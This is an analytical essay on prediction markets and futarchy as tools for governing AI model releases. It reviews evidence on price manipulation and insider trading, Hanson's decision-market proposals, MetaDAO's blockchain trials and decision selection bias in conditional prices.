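A market on whether a particular model will cause a serious incident would be more useful to a regulator than one on national employment, but it would also give the developer and its rivals a reason to interfere. They could use price manipulation, which is trading to mislead the people who read the price. A developer might bet against an incident, at a loss, to bring the forecast below the regulator's threshold. Outcome manipulation is changing the event itself to win a bet. Someone who has bought 10,000 "yes" contracts at 3 cents each would make $9,700 by causing the incident. Insider trading is trading on confidential information, as an employee would do by buying the same contracts after seeing an alarming test result.

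Insider trading can make the forecast more accurate. If the employee's purchases raise the price from 2% to 4%, and 4% is the right figure, the regulator is better informed, even though the employee has broken a duty to the company. But insider trading can also reveal things that ought to stay secret. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes insider trading on prediction markets as rampant and says it broadcasts such secrets to the world.

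ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes a race among exchanges to curb insider trading, and Hong (2026), in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*, writes that Kalshi wants to prove it is policing the problem. Leaks can be hard to prove, since a correct long-shot bet may also be luck. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary, according to KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

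These cases come from politics and war, but a market on an AI release would raise the same problem, since a company's employees see test results and launch plans before anyone else. If the exchange bans those employees from trading, it loses the traders who know most. A regulator that wants the test results would do better to require the company to disclose them.

Insiders also make price manipulation easier. Traders usually can't tell why somebody is buying. If the buyer might know something, it is reasonable for them to move their estimates towards the new price, and a manipulator can exploit this.

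### The Policy Analysis Market

Fear of manipulation helped end a US government project in 2003. The Policy Analysis Market would have let people trade on outcomes such as political instability, military activity and economic growth in Middle Eastern countries. Two senators called it a "terror market" and urged an immediate halt, and the government cancelled it before it opened. Some people worried that terrorists would place bets to draw attention away from their real targets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulating a market with few participants could create a false sense of security or alarm.

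Stiglitz's warning applies to any thin market, but part of the public argument was about a market that nobody had proposed. Traders could not have bet on where or when terrorists would strike, as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. The cancellation is evidence about politics, but because the proposed market never opened, it is not evidence about whether manipulation would have worked.

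### How a manipulator could make prices more accurate

Hanson, who had helped to design the cancelled market, and the economist Ryan Oprea argued that manipulators can do more good than harm. The model in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) includes a trader who is willing to lose money to move the price close to a target. The other traders know the target only roughly.

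Suppose traders expect a developer to sell 5,000 incident contracts to make its model look safe. They allow for this, so selling 5,000 doesn't lower the price. If the developer sells 7,000, the price is too low, and if it sells only 3,000, the price is too high. On average the manipulation doesn't shift the price. It only adds random errors, which anyone who finds out the true risk can profit from.

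Hanson and Oprea adapt a standard model of informed trading by the economist Albert Kyle. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, one trader knows what a contract is worth, and her expected profit is

σs/2,

where σ is the standard deviation of the contract's value, given what everyone else knows, and s is the standard deviation of the number of contracts that uninformed people buy or sell. If σ is 2 cents and s is 10,000 contracts, she expects to make $100. If a manipulator's unpredictable trades double s, she expects $200.

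This does not by itself make the price more accurate. The informed trader can hide larger trades among the extra noise, and the price still removes exactly half of the original uncertainty (measured as variance). Accuracy improves only if the higher profit leads people to do more research.

The argument therefore depends on assumptions about traders. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that they are risk-neutral and can get better information by making an effort. Traders who were risk-averse or short of money would correct only part of an error. Traders must also be right on average about what the manipulator wants. If its motives are hidden, they may mistake its trades for an insider's.

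In *Rah Price Manipulators*, an Overcoming Bias post summarising the argument, Hanson says that wealthy interests trying to influence legislation would be good for markets on climate change. Outsiders can study the climate with public data but can't study an unreleased AI model in the same way, so a larger reward for research may produce little extra information about the model's risks.

### Attempts that failed

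Economists have tested manipulation at racetracks, in laboratories and on public websites, though never in a market that guided an AI release. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses, cancelled them, and compared each horse with another in the same race that had similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew in slightly more money from other people, but the net effect was close to zero. An earlier draft (Camerer, 1996) concluded that bettors did not mistake the bets for information, but the published article suggests that some did and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

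Racetrack betting differs from a prediction market because bettors share a pool of money and nobody knows the final odds when they bet. Camerer also withdrew each bet after about 12 minutes, whereas a developer could leave its bet in place for months.

In a laboratory test that Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter reported in 2006, volunteers traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half learned the second, so together they could identify the payout. Some also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

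In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues), the manipulators instead earned a bonus when people watching the market made a particular forecast. They tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate than before. In both experiments, the manipulators bore their own trading losses. Each also had a reason to let the others pay for the manipulation, since all would benefit if it worked.

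Attempts outside the laboratory had similar results. Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, a political party called on its supporters to inflate its price in a prediction market, but the effect was short-lived. The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election and studied a century of earlier attempts. Prices usually moved at first, then soon returned close to their previous levels. But with so few markets, it is hard to know where prices would have gone without the bets.

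### Manipulators who misled their audience

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave the manipulator much stronger incentives. In each of 20 rounds, eight traders bet on whether a hidden event was "black" or "white", and each saw a private signal that was right two times in three. If six signals pointed to black and two to white, the odds of black were 2⁶ to 2², or 16 to 1, so a price reflecting all the traders' information would have been 94%.

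In 16 of the rounds, there was also a manipulator who knew the true answer and held a third of all the money in the market. Deck and colleagues paid the manipulator up to $12.50 a round, based only on how much a separate group of 30 forecasters invested in the wrong answer, not on the manipulator's own trading profits or losses.

In two sessions without manipulators, the correlations between the average price and the ideal price were 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. The forecasters did no better than guessing, and those with no experience of such markets did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

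The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, even though they had no reason to care about profit, and the ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. This is the reverse of Hanson and Oprea's mechanism, in which informed traders profit at the manipulator's expense. Here the manipulator was also the best-informed person in the market, and a developer that bets on its own model would often be in the same position.

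The offers to buy and sell remained informative. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, and the most successful forecasters watched the balance of offers instead of the price. A regulator could do the same on an exchange with an order book, at least until manipulators started posting misleading offers. An automated market maker such as Hanson's has no order book to watch.

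The experiment shows that manipulation can destroy a market's value to its readers, but not how often this would happen. Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, and they ran only one session of each kind, so the result depends on one group of eight traders.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions and added decision-makers. Four "managers" watched eight traders' prices and then voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state of the world, lost 400 if it didn't, and earned 100 for keeping the status quo. Voting for a policy therefore made sense only if a manager was more than 62.5% sure that it matched the true state.

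Without manipulators, the highest price identified the true state in over 90% of markets. With two traders who gained from a harmful policy, accuracy fell to 75% when everyone knew about them and to 68% when the others knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators. Following the highest price would still have been worthwhile, since even at 68% accuracy it would have earned an average of 144 points. But the managers often ignored the price or voted against it, and ended up with less than if they had always kept the status quo.

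Even when the market contained no manipulators, managers who did not know that gave up 37% of what the right policy could have earned them. A company that dislikes a market's forecast might therefore benefit from persuading a regulator that somebody has rigged the market, without making any trades itself.

### Shocks to 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users create their own markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets and randomly assigned each to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5, or no bet. AI was the largest category, with 103 questions.

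The bets opened a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. If the upward and downward shocks faded equally, about 2.8 points of each 5-point shock remained after 60 days. Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random which markets to push up and which to push down, so they did not have to guess where prices would have gone otherwise.

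Busier markets recovered faster. The table shows the gap that remained after a week. For the first four features, it compares markets at or above the median with markets below the median. For the last feature, it compares questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find an outside estimate, with questions that did not.

| Feature of the market | Gap where high or present | Gap where low or absent | p-value of the difference |
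|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.04 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |
| Outside estimate on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so something else about the busy markets may explain their faster recovery. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, a gap of 6.3 points remained.

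The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. Users traded in a currency they could donate to charity but not withdraw. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than about $2. This exclusion also removed many questions with prices close to 0% or 100%, so the results may not apply to rare harms.

Manipulation still worked when real money was at stake. After Manifold introduced a currency that users could redeem for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets, moving each price by 4 points with bets that averaged $15.72. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 4.6 in six days, after which Manifold closed most of the markets. Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, possibly because these markets were more active. Rasooly and Rozzi think both tests understate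 the danger, since a real manipulator could bet repeatedly or post persuasive comments.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is whether traders learn from the price. In a computer model, Rasooly and Rozzi gave each trader a private estimate π and let the trader adjust it to

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where p is the market price and λ measures how far the trader defers to it. Suppose a trader's private estimate is 50% and a manipulator raises the price to 55%. If λ is 0.4, the trader now believes 52% and has less reason to bet against the new price. With 11 traders who ignored the price, about 40% of a 5-point shock eventually disappeared. When λ was 0.8, only 16% did, and when traders deferred completely, none did.

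Racegoers see many races and can study each horse's record, so they probably agree in advance on roughly what the odds should be. Traders on Manifold often had little to consult except the price. An incident market on a new model would be more like Manifold in this respect. A regulator could help by publishing an expert panel's forecast beside the market, although the evidence for this, from questions that also appeared on Metaculus, is only suggestive.

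The effect of manipulation also depends on how much other traders know and how much money they have. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, 40% of the shock disappeared with 11 traders and 82% with 61. In the 2006 laboratory markets, the traders together knew the answer and which way the manipulators were pushing the price, whereas Deck and colleagues' traders had only weak signals and faced an opponent who knew the answer.

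A moderate trade may distort prices the longest, because a tiny one changes little and a huge one may look implausible. But in a market with a lot of money, a large trade costs more to reverse and may look more like the work of an insider, so its effect could also last. Nobody has run a comparable randomised test in a very large market, so we cannot conclude from the billions of dollars now traded on Kalshi and Polymarket that their prices are safe from manipulation.

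A racetrack bettor also learns the result within minutes, whereas a trader who corrects a price on Manifold may wait months to be paid. None of the experiments varied the waiting time alone, so its effect is uncertain. Someone manipulating a market to influence a deployment decision may not need a lasting effect, because if the regulator reads the price on a known date, the price only has to be wrong that day. Using the average price over several weeks would make the regulator harder to fool, because the manipulator would have to keep the price wrong for longer.

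### What it would cost to move a forecast about a release

Suppose a regulator will allow a release only if the market price implies a risk of a serious incident below 1%. In one case, the true risk is 2% and the developer wants to lower the price to 0.5%. In another, the true risk is 0.5% and a rival wants to raise the price to 2%. The table shows how much each would have to spend in a market that uses Hanson's automated market maker, for three values of the liquidity parameter b. The expected loss is much smaller than the stake because the trader usually gets most of the money back.

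| Liquidity (b) | Developer's stake | Developer's expected loss | Rival's stake | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,386 | $13 | $15 | $8 |
| $100,000 | $138,600 | $1,284 | $1,519 | $818 |
| $16 million | $22.2 million | $205,000 | $243,000 | $131,000 |

If the release would earn the developer $100 million in its first month, even the most liquid of these markets would be cheap to manipulate. A year's interest at 4% on the $22.2 million would add about $890,000 to the developer's cost, bringing it to about $1.1 million. That cost would also be small for a rival that expected to gain $10 million in sales from a delay.

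Traders would be more likely to correct the developer's manipulation than the rival's, since they have more to gain by raising a price that understates a rare harm than by lowering one that overstates it. But a ban on insider trading would exclude the people most likely to know that the developer's model is dangerous.

A limit on each trader's stake would hinder the developer but not the rival. With b at $1,000 and a limit of $500, like the one in Iowa, a developer using a single account could lower the price only to about 1.2%, and would need accomplices or false accounts to get it below the threshold. The rival's $15 would be far below the limit.

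More liquidity makes both kinds of price manipulation more expensive, but it also increases the reward for outcome manipulation. Traders who caused the incident could win up to the sponsor's maximum loss, which is about $63 million if the market opens at 2% and b is $16 million.

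## Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Under futarchy, market prices decide which policy becomes law, so nobody can ignore a price they suspect is rigged, the way a regulator could if the prices were only advice. Hanson (1999) started with a milder idea in *Decision Markets*. Traders would estimate, for example, how much crime there would be with and without gun control, the public would learn to trust the estimates, and politicians would have to give them some weight. In the first version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000), he gave the markets the power to decide. He expanded the paper under the same title (Hanson, 2007) and published it in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* (Hanson, 2013).

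In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as two joined systems, one for combining people's values and one for combining their information. He would replace only the system for combining information.

### What Hanson thinks democracy gets wrong

Hanson argues in his 2007 paper that democracies often adopt policies that somebody already knew would hurt most voters. Only 29% of American adults could name their member of Congress. On tariffs and immigration, policy often followed public opinion more closely than expert advice. Hanson suspects the damage is very large, because growth rates differ enormously between countries and some countries became poorer by adopting policies that experts knew were harmful. In the 2000 version, he adds that experts are a poor remedy, since official advisers have little direct incentive to be right.

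Some of this evidence fits other explanations. A voter who supports a tariff may know that it raises prices and still want to protect steelworkers, which is a value judgment. A powerful group may also get a government to adopt a policy that everyone knows is harmful. Hanson answers that representatives could give extra weight to the outcomes the group wants and let traders find the most efficient way to achieve them.

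Hanson also has to show that markets gather information better than the alternatives. Betting odds have improved on racetrack experts' predictions, and orange-juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts. But he conceded in 2007 that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, which are the main alternative for a question like the risk from an AI model.

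The remaining assumption is that people can tell afterwards whether a country has done well. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls "GDP+", and oversee the agencies that calculate it. A simple version would average the square root of GDP over future years, giving later years slightly less weight. Taking the square root makes an extra billion dollars count for less in a rich country than in a poor one. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness, and give some weight to foreigners and animals.

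### How a pair of conditional contracts works

Suppose parliament has defined a welfare index that runs from 0 to 1, and someone proposes abolishing a tariff. A bank accepts $1 and issues two vouchers. One, an "abolish dollar", is worth $1 if the country abolishes the tariff by a stated date, and the other, a "keep dollar", is worth $1 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, because it will redeem exactly one of them.

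The bank will also exchange an abolish dollar for two contracts. One pays the value of the index in dollars and the other pays the rest of the dollar, so if the index is 0.62, they pay 62 cents and 38 cents. Both are worthless if the tariff stays. People trade the first contract for abolish dollars, and its price is a forecast of what the index will be if the tariff is abolished.

Dana expects the index to be 0.62 without the tariff, but the contract costs only 0.60 abolish dollars. She pays the bank $600 for 600 vouchers of each kind, then spends all her abolish dollars on 1,000 contracts.

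| Outcome | Value of 1,000 contracts | Value of 600 keep dollars | Dana's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff stays | $0 | $600 | $0 |
| Tariff goes, index is 0.62 | $620 | $0 | $20 |
| Tariff goes, index is 0.55 | $550 | $0 | −$50 |

If the tariff stays, Dana gets her stake back, which has the same effect as cancelling the trade.

In a second market, people use keep dollars to trade contracts on what the index will be if the tariff stays. If the price there is 0.57, traders expect the index to be 0.03 higher without the tariff, so the country abolishes it. The contracts in the second market then become worthless, while Dana can hold hers until the agencies publish the index or sell them sooner.

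Hanson would have people bet with index fund shares or inflation-linked bonds instead of cash, so that their stakes earn a return until the bets are settled.

### The adoption rule and its safeguards

Under Hanson's basic rule, a proposal becomes law at once if one market clearly estimates that it would raise welfare as the country defines it today, unless another clearly estimates that it would lower welfare as the country will define it after a delay, such as a year.

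The second part protects against mistakes in the definition. Suppose the index leaves out river pollution, and a proposal would let factories dump waste in rivers. Traders who expect parliament to add pollution to the index within the year can bet that the proposal would lower the revised index, and a clear price in their favour would block the proposal. This works only for mistakes that representatives would notice and correct in time.

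Hanson gives sample figures for a cautious version. Anyone could pay $100,000 to make a proposal, and would get back ten times that amount if it passed. For a proposal to pass, the difference between the two prices would have to average at least twice the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, in each of two consecutive weeks. If that gap were 1 cent in both tariff markets, the 3-cent difference would be enough.

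Other safeguards protect the measure. No market could approve a substantial change in how agencies define or measure welfare, because traders would approve a policy that merely inflated the statistics. Several agencies could calculate the index separately, with the median as the official figure. Courts would strike down a definition that effectively set policy, such as one that awarded a huge bonus for building a particular road. They could also reject policies that violated a bill of rights.

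Most decisions are too small to visibly affect national welfare. Hanson would therefore use the markets to approve general rules for making small decisions. A country might adopt a rule for judging every new stadium by a market forecast of its profits or of regional welfare.

### Markets that advise and markets that decide

A conditional market can also be purely advisory. Hanson's *Policy Markets* calls a market advisory when its main purpose is to inform a choice through its price. The Iowa Electronic Markets provided an early example in 1996, when their prices implied that Bob Dole was a weak candidate against Bill Clinton. The prices always implied that some other Republican would win a larger share of the vote, but the party still nominated Dole.

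Leaders who treat a market price as advice can allow for things the measure leaves out and disregard a price that looks rigged, but they can also disregard one that is merely inconvenient. Hanson gives a technical reason for letting the market decide instead. If officials know something traders don't, conditional prices can be misleading as advice, a problem called decision selection bias. He thinks a binding market avoids this as long as traders know exactly when the decision will be made.

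A binding market also gives people with a stake in the decision a reason to trade, and others a reason to trade against them. Hanson argued in 2007 that a market with power over an important policy therefore could not stay thinly traded. In a later post, *Futarchy Details*, he also recommends subsidies worth, on average, about a third of the value that proposals add.

### An illustration with the release board

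No AI company is known to decide releases this way, but the board from the first section could apply the design as follows.

| Date | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Publish a score for the results of a release, with the method for calculating it | Board, ideally with a regulator's approval |
| March 1 | Publish two options: release on April 1, or withhold the model for a year | Company |
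| March 1–31 | Trade contracts on the score given release and the score given withholding | Anyone, including employees |
| March 31 | Compare average prices over the past two weeks, choose an option and cancel the other market | Exchange |
| March 31 a year later | Publish the score and pay the remaining contracts | Independent auditors and exchange |

Hanson points out that if traders expect a rejected proposal to go ahead soon anyway, the two prices will be nearly the same, and the difference may be too small to justify approval. So the company has to promise to withhold the model for a full year.

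Suppose the score uses Adams's valuations and runs from 0, for a loss of $1 trillion with no benefit, to 1, for a benefit of $10 billion with no harm. If withholding the model brings neither benefit nor harm, it scores 0.990. The table shows the prices traders would set if everyone shared the same forecast, and how the result changes if the board adopts Baker's $5 trillion valuation of the harm.

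| Valuation in the score | Forecast of added risk | Price given release | Price given withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.5% | 99.5 cents | 99.0 cents | Release |
| Baker | 0.5% | 99.5 cents | 99.8 cents | Withhold |
| Adams | 2% | 98.0 cents | 99.0 cents | Withhold |

Adams and Baker have to settle their dispute in January, when the board sets the score. Clark, who puts the risk at 2%, can bet on that forecast in March. The directors no longer vote on the release itself, so none of them can present a preference as a forecast at the last moment.

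The prices, however, are very close together. Under Hanson's sample rule, the half-cent difference in the first row would count as clear only if the gap between buying and selling prices were below a quarter of a cent. On Polymarket's contract about Anthropic's valuation, that gap was 1.8 cents.

The board could widen the difference by limiting how much harm counts toward the score. But if it capped the net loss at $20 billion, traders would favour release even at a 2% risk of a trillion-dollar disaster, because the score would leave out nearly all of the loss. Harm that appeared after the auditors published the score wouldn't count either.

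Extinction is a further problem because nobody would be left to collect on the contracts. Hanson suggests that the welfare measure could include later estimates of how likely various kinds of destruction had been. A year after the release, a panel would estimate how close the model had come to causing a catastrophe, and traders in March would be betting on that estimate. The panel would know more than anyone did at the time of the release, but a small group of experts would again be making the most difficult judgment.

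### Early trials and an office retreat

Few organisations have tried the idea. Hanson mentions two trials, one by Peter McCluskey on the 2008 US presidential race and one at a foreign government's health organisation. He says the health organisation has not authorised him to reveal more, so outsiders cannot assess that trial.

In 2022, staff at AI Impacts, a research group with seven employees, created about 20 markets on Manifold to help them choose evening activities at a work retreat (Heninger, 2022, *Notes on an Experiment with Markets*). In many of these markets, people bet on whether the average rating for an evening would exceed 8 out of 10 if the group did a particular thing, such as playing a party game. Everyone submitted a rating anonymously, and the markets closed the next morning.

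The markets had little effect on what people did, though one employee used a market to argue for the hot tub. On the first evening, a guitar sing-along had the best forecast but never took place. The most popular activity seems to have been a spontaneous game of table tennis, which had no market.

Heninger gives several reasons. Most of the staff didn't know what their colleagues enjoyed, so they had little information to bet on. One activity had only a weak effect on the rating for a whole evening, and checking prices was more formal than the way the group normally made plans. The trial provides little evidence about accuracy, but the second reason also applies to AI releases. When many other things affect the measure, traders can't forecast much of a difference between the options.

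### MetaDAO and other blockchain organisations

The largest trials of futarchy are in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that use software on a blockchain to hold money and carry out decisions. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) published a long discussion of futarchy as a way to run DAOs. Most DAOs give each member votes in proportion to the tokens they own, which can concentrate power. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) found that the largest voter had a median share of about 42%, and the ten largest together had about 98%.

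MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has used decision markets since 2023 and runs them for other organisations. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* explains that each proposal has a "pass" market and a "fail" market, in which people trade the organisation's token. If the proposal passes, only the trades in the pass market go through. To pass, a proposal needs an average token price about 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market, according to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. A 3% rule would not work for the release board in the illustration, because even a completely safe release would raise the price by only 1%.

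The sums were small at first. According to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, traders exchanged $2.26 million on the platform between May 2024 and early 2025. Coinlive's translation of the report gives 10,318 trades, averaging $219 each and 246 per decision, which implies about 42 decisions with roughly $54,000 traded on each. Sanctum, one of the organisations using the platform, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, although some may have come hoping for free tokens. Participation elsewhere was low, partly because organisations kept ordinary voting alongside the markets. MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Metaproph3t, told Blockworks that he had not foreseen how hard the system would be for people to learn.

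In late 2025 MetaDAO introduced a market maker that lends decision markets part of the money from ordinary token trading, according to Pine Analytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. These loans address thin trading without a separate sponsor. MetaDAO also hosted six token sales that quarter, up from one in each previous quarter.

The evidence as of late 2026 is mixed. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counts 22 DAOs in which decision markets govern $50.5 million, an average of about $2.3 million each. Galaxy has a financial interest in the field. Bipsiq's *Umia Raises $6 Million Through UMIA Token Auction* (2026) reports that Galaxy's venture arm took part in a token auction for Umia, one of the platforms Galaxy's research covers.

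DefiLlama's figures for the last quarter of 2026 imply a price of about $1.93 for MetaDAO's own token, 82% below its peak of $10.84 in October 2025. The platform's revenue fell from $1.82 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $534,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Only about $350 of the $217,000 in revenue recorded partway through the fourth quarter came from the conditional markets, which suggests that they had very little trading or charged very low fees.

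The markets do not have complete control either. According to a Blockworks profile, a company that provides services to MetaDAO directs six key holders, any three of whom can remove or cancel proposals. This is a sensible precaution against software errors and attacks, but it gives a few people a veto over the result.

### What a token price can test

A token price is an unusually easy goal to measure because it changes from minute to minute and no agency has to calculate it. Most token holders also want it to rise. A trader in MetaDAO's markets receives tokens or cash as soon as the decision is made, without waiting years for a welfare index. The trials can therefore show whether people will trade, whether the software works and whether organisations will follow the prices, but not whether representatives could define social welfare or whether agencies could measure it honestly.

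Even a token price reflects only large decisions. Blockworks gives the example of asking a market whether a DAO should change its mascot, which is useless because nobody would expect the answer to affect the price. Designing the market also involves value judgments, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may make them even if the members approve the market in a routine vote.

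MetaDAO's token fell, but a rise or fall alone doesn't show whether its markets chose well, since the organisation might have done better or worse under ordinary voting. A better test would randomly assign comparable proposals to decision markets or ordinary votes, then compare the results.

An AI company that copied MetaDAO would use its share price as the goal. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so the price would reflect only a small part of a trillion-dollar harm to other people. A board could do well by that measure and still release a model that society would want it to withhold.

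### The strongest case and Hanson's conditions

In *My Best Idea*, published thirty years after he first posted the proposal, Hanson (2026) argues that most organisations are bad at achieving their own goals, so a method that reliably achieved any feasible goal would be enormously valuable even if it sometimes failed. He adds that an idea with a 5% chance of success is worth trying if success would pay back thirty times the cost, because the expected return is one and a half times the cost.

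The argument is especially strong inside a company, where people who know about a problem may be afraid to mention it. In one of Hanson's examples, a company must dismiss its chief executive if the stock price conditional on dismissal is clearly higher than the price conditional on keeping them. A junior employee can bet anonymously that the company would do better without the chief executive, whose own trades are public. Employees at an AI company who think a model is unsafe could also bet anonymously against its release, without convincing the executives or risking their jobs.

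Hanson attaches two conditions to this approach in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. People with access to the decision-makers' information should be free to trade, and the organisation should announce the time of the decision just beforehand. *Futarchy Details* adds a statistical test for whether the difference between prices could be noise, and proposes auctioning a limited number of slots for proposals so that traders have time to study each one.

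The hardest problem Hanson knows of is still unsolved. Suppose investors have put $100 into an organisation whose goal is to attract as much capital as possible, and someone offers another $1 in return for 60% of the ownership. If this didn't affect other investment, it would raise total capital by $1, so traders should approve it, even though it mostly takes wealth from the existing owners. Rules against such proposals might help, but Hanson isn't sure how best to design them.

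An AI company would have difficulty meeting the condition about insiders, because employees who trade could reveal secrets. It would also need a measure of harm that outsiders trust and can calculate within a reasonable time.

Hanson recommended starting with simulations and laboratory experiments, then moving to decisions in companies and government agencies before anyone changed a national constitution. An AI company could begin with a choice whose results it can measure within weeks, such as which of two versions of a coding tool to offer its customers.

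## Whether conditional prices show what a decision would cause

A company choosing between two versions of a coding tool can offer each to different customers and compare the results. It can't both release and withhold the same advanced model, so a board that used a decision market would depend on the prices to show what difference a release would make. Critics of futarchy argue that even perfectly accurate conditional prices can get this wrong. The argument has four steps:

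1. To decide well, the board needs to know the causal effect of release.
2. A contract on harm, conditional on release, pays only if the company releases the model, so traders price it for the circumstances in which that happens.
3. Those circumstances may differ from others in ways that also affect the harm, because something led the company to release.
4. The price can therefore differ from the risk that a decision to release would create.

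Decision selection bias is the gap that arises between a conditional price and a decision's causal effect when the decision depends on information not yet in the price. A liquid market with honest traders doesn't remove this gap, because the price is a good forecast of the outcome given that the decision is made, rather than of the decision's effect on the outcome.

### A release after hidden tests

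Suppose a developer tests a new model in private. Everyone knows that the tests have an 80% chance of coming back clean and a 20% chance of coming back bad. They also know that releasing the model carries a 1% risk of a serious incident within a year if the results are clean, and a 20% risk if they are bad. Releasing the model whatever the tests show would therefore carry a risk of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%.

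Traders can't see the test results, but they know that the developer always releases a model after clean tests and releases it a quarter of the time after bad ones. Out of 100 such models, it would release 80 with clean results and 5 with bad results. On average, the 80 would cause 0.8 incidents in total and the 5 would cause 1, so the price of an incident conditional on release would be 1.8/85, or about 2.1%.

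Both figures are correct answers to different questions. An insurer that knows only that the model has been released should use 2.1%. Someone who hasn't seen the test results and is deciding whether to release the model should use 4.8%. A director who has read the results needs neither figure, because the risk is either 1% or 20%, depending on those results.

The comparison with withholding can be even more misleading. A withheld model can still do harm if somebody steals it, and a thief could do more damage with a dangerous model. Suppose the risk from a withheld model is 0.2% after clean test results and 4% after bad ones.

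| | Clean tests | Bad tests | Risk if the board ignores the tests | Conditional price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Withhold | 0.2% | 4% | 0.96% | 4% |

Whatever the tests show, releasing a model is five times as risky as withholding it. The conditional prices make release look about half as risky as withholding because the developer withholds only models with bad test results, so the price for withholding reflects only the risk of dangerous models.

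A board that started to follow these prices would also change the risk they estimate. The 2.1% depends on the developer's screening. If the board released every model priced below 3% and stopped looking at the tests, the risk would rise to 4.8%, and the price would be too low until traders noticed the change.

The bias could also run the other way. If a developer mainly releases its most capable models, and those are also the most dangerous, the price conditional on release will overstate the risk of releasing a typical model.

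### Earlier statements of the problem

Hanson described the bias before most of his critics did. He discussed it in a talk in October 1999. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a potential problem alongside thin markets, and he covered it again in two 2006 papers.

The blog post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) shows that conditional prices can differ from causal effects even when nobody has private information. In its example, seven futures are equally likely, and North Korea attacks the United States in two of them whoever becomes president, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 under either candidate. Hillary Clinton wins in three of the futures and Jeb Bush in four, and each set includes one attack. The conditional prices are therefore 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush. They differ because whether the North Korean leader stays in power affects both the election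 and the risk of war. Voters who followed these prices would choose Bush to reduce the risk of an attack, even though their choice would not change it.

*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) compares conditional markets to observational studies in medicine, which can mistake a correlation for an effect. One market, which used internet points instead of money, put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. They may also have thought declaring one would show that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and so likely to take other dangerous steps. The prices are consistent with either explanation.

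Setting the dates carefully solves only part of the problem. If a contract covers incidents in the year after a release, those incidents can't have caused the release, but something hidden can still cause both. For example, a new chief executive who cares little about safety might release the model and also cut the staff who watch for misuse. The price conditional on release would include the effect of the staff cuts, even if the board could release the model and keep the staff.

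### The coin market

In 2025 Dynomight returned to the subject with a simpler example. Coin A is known to land heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. For each coin, people trade a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the trades on the other.

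Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold, under rules that let traders learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Before that, traders bid coin B up to 90 cents, although everyone knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a Manifold newsletter, reports that another user opened derivative markets on both coins to correct the prices, but the large gap remained.

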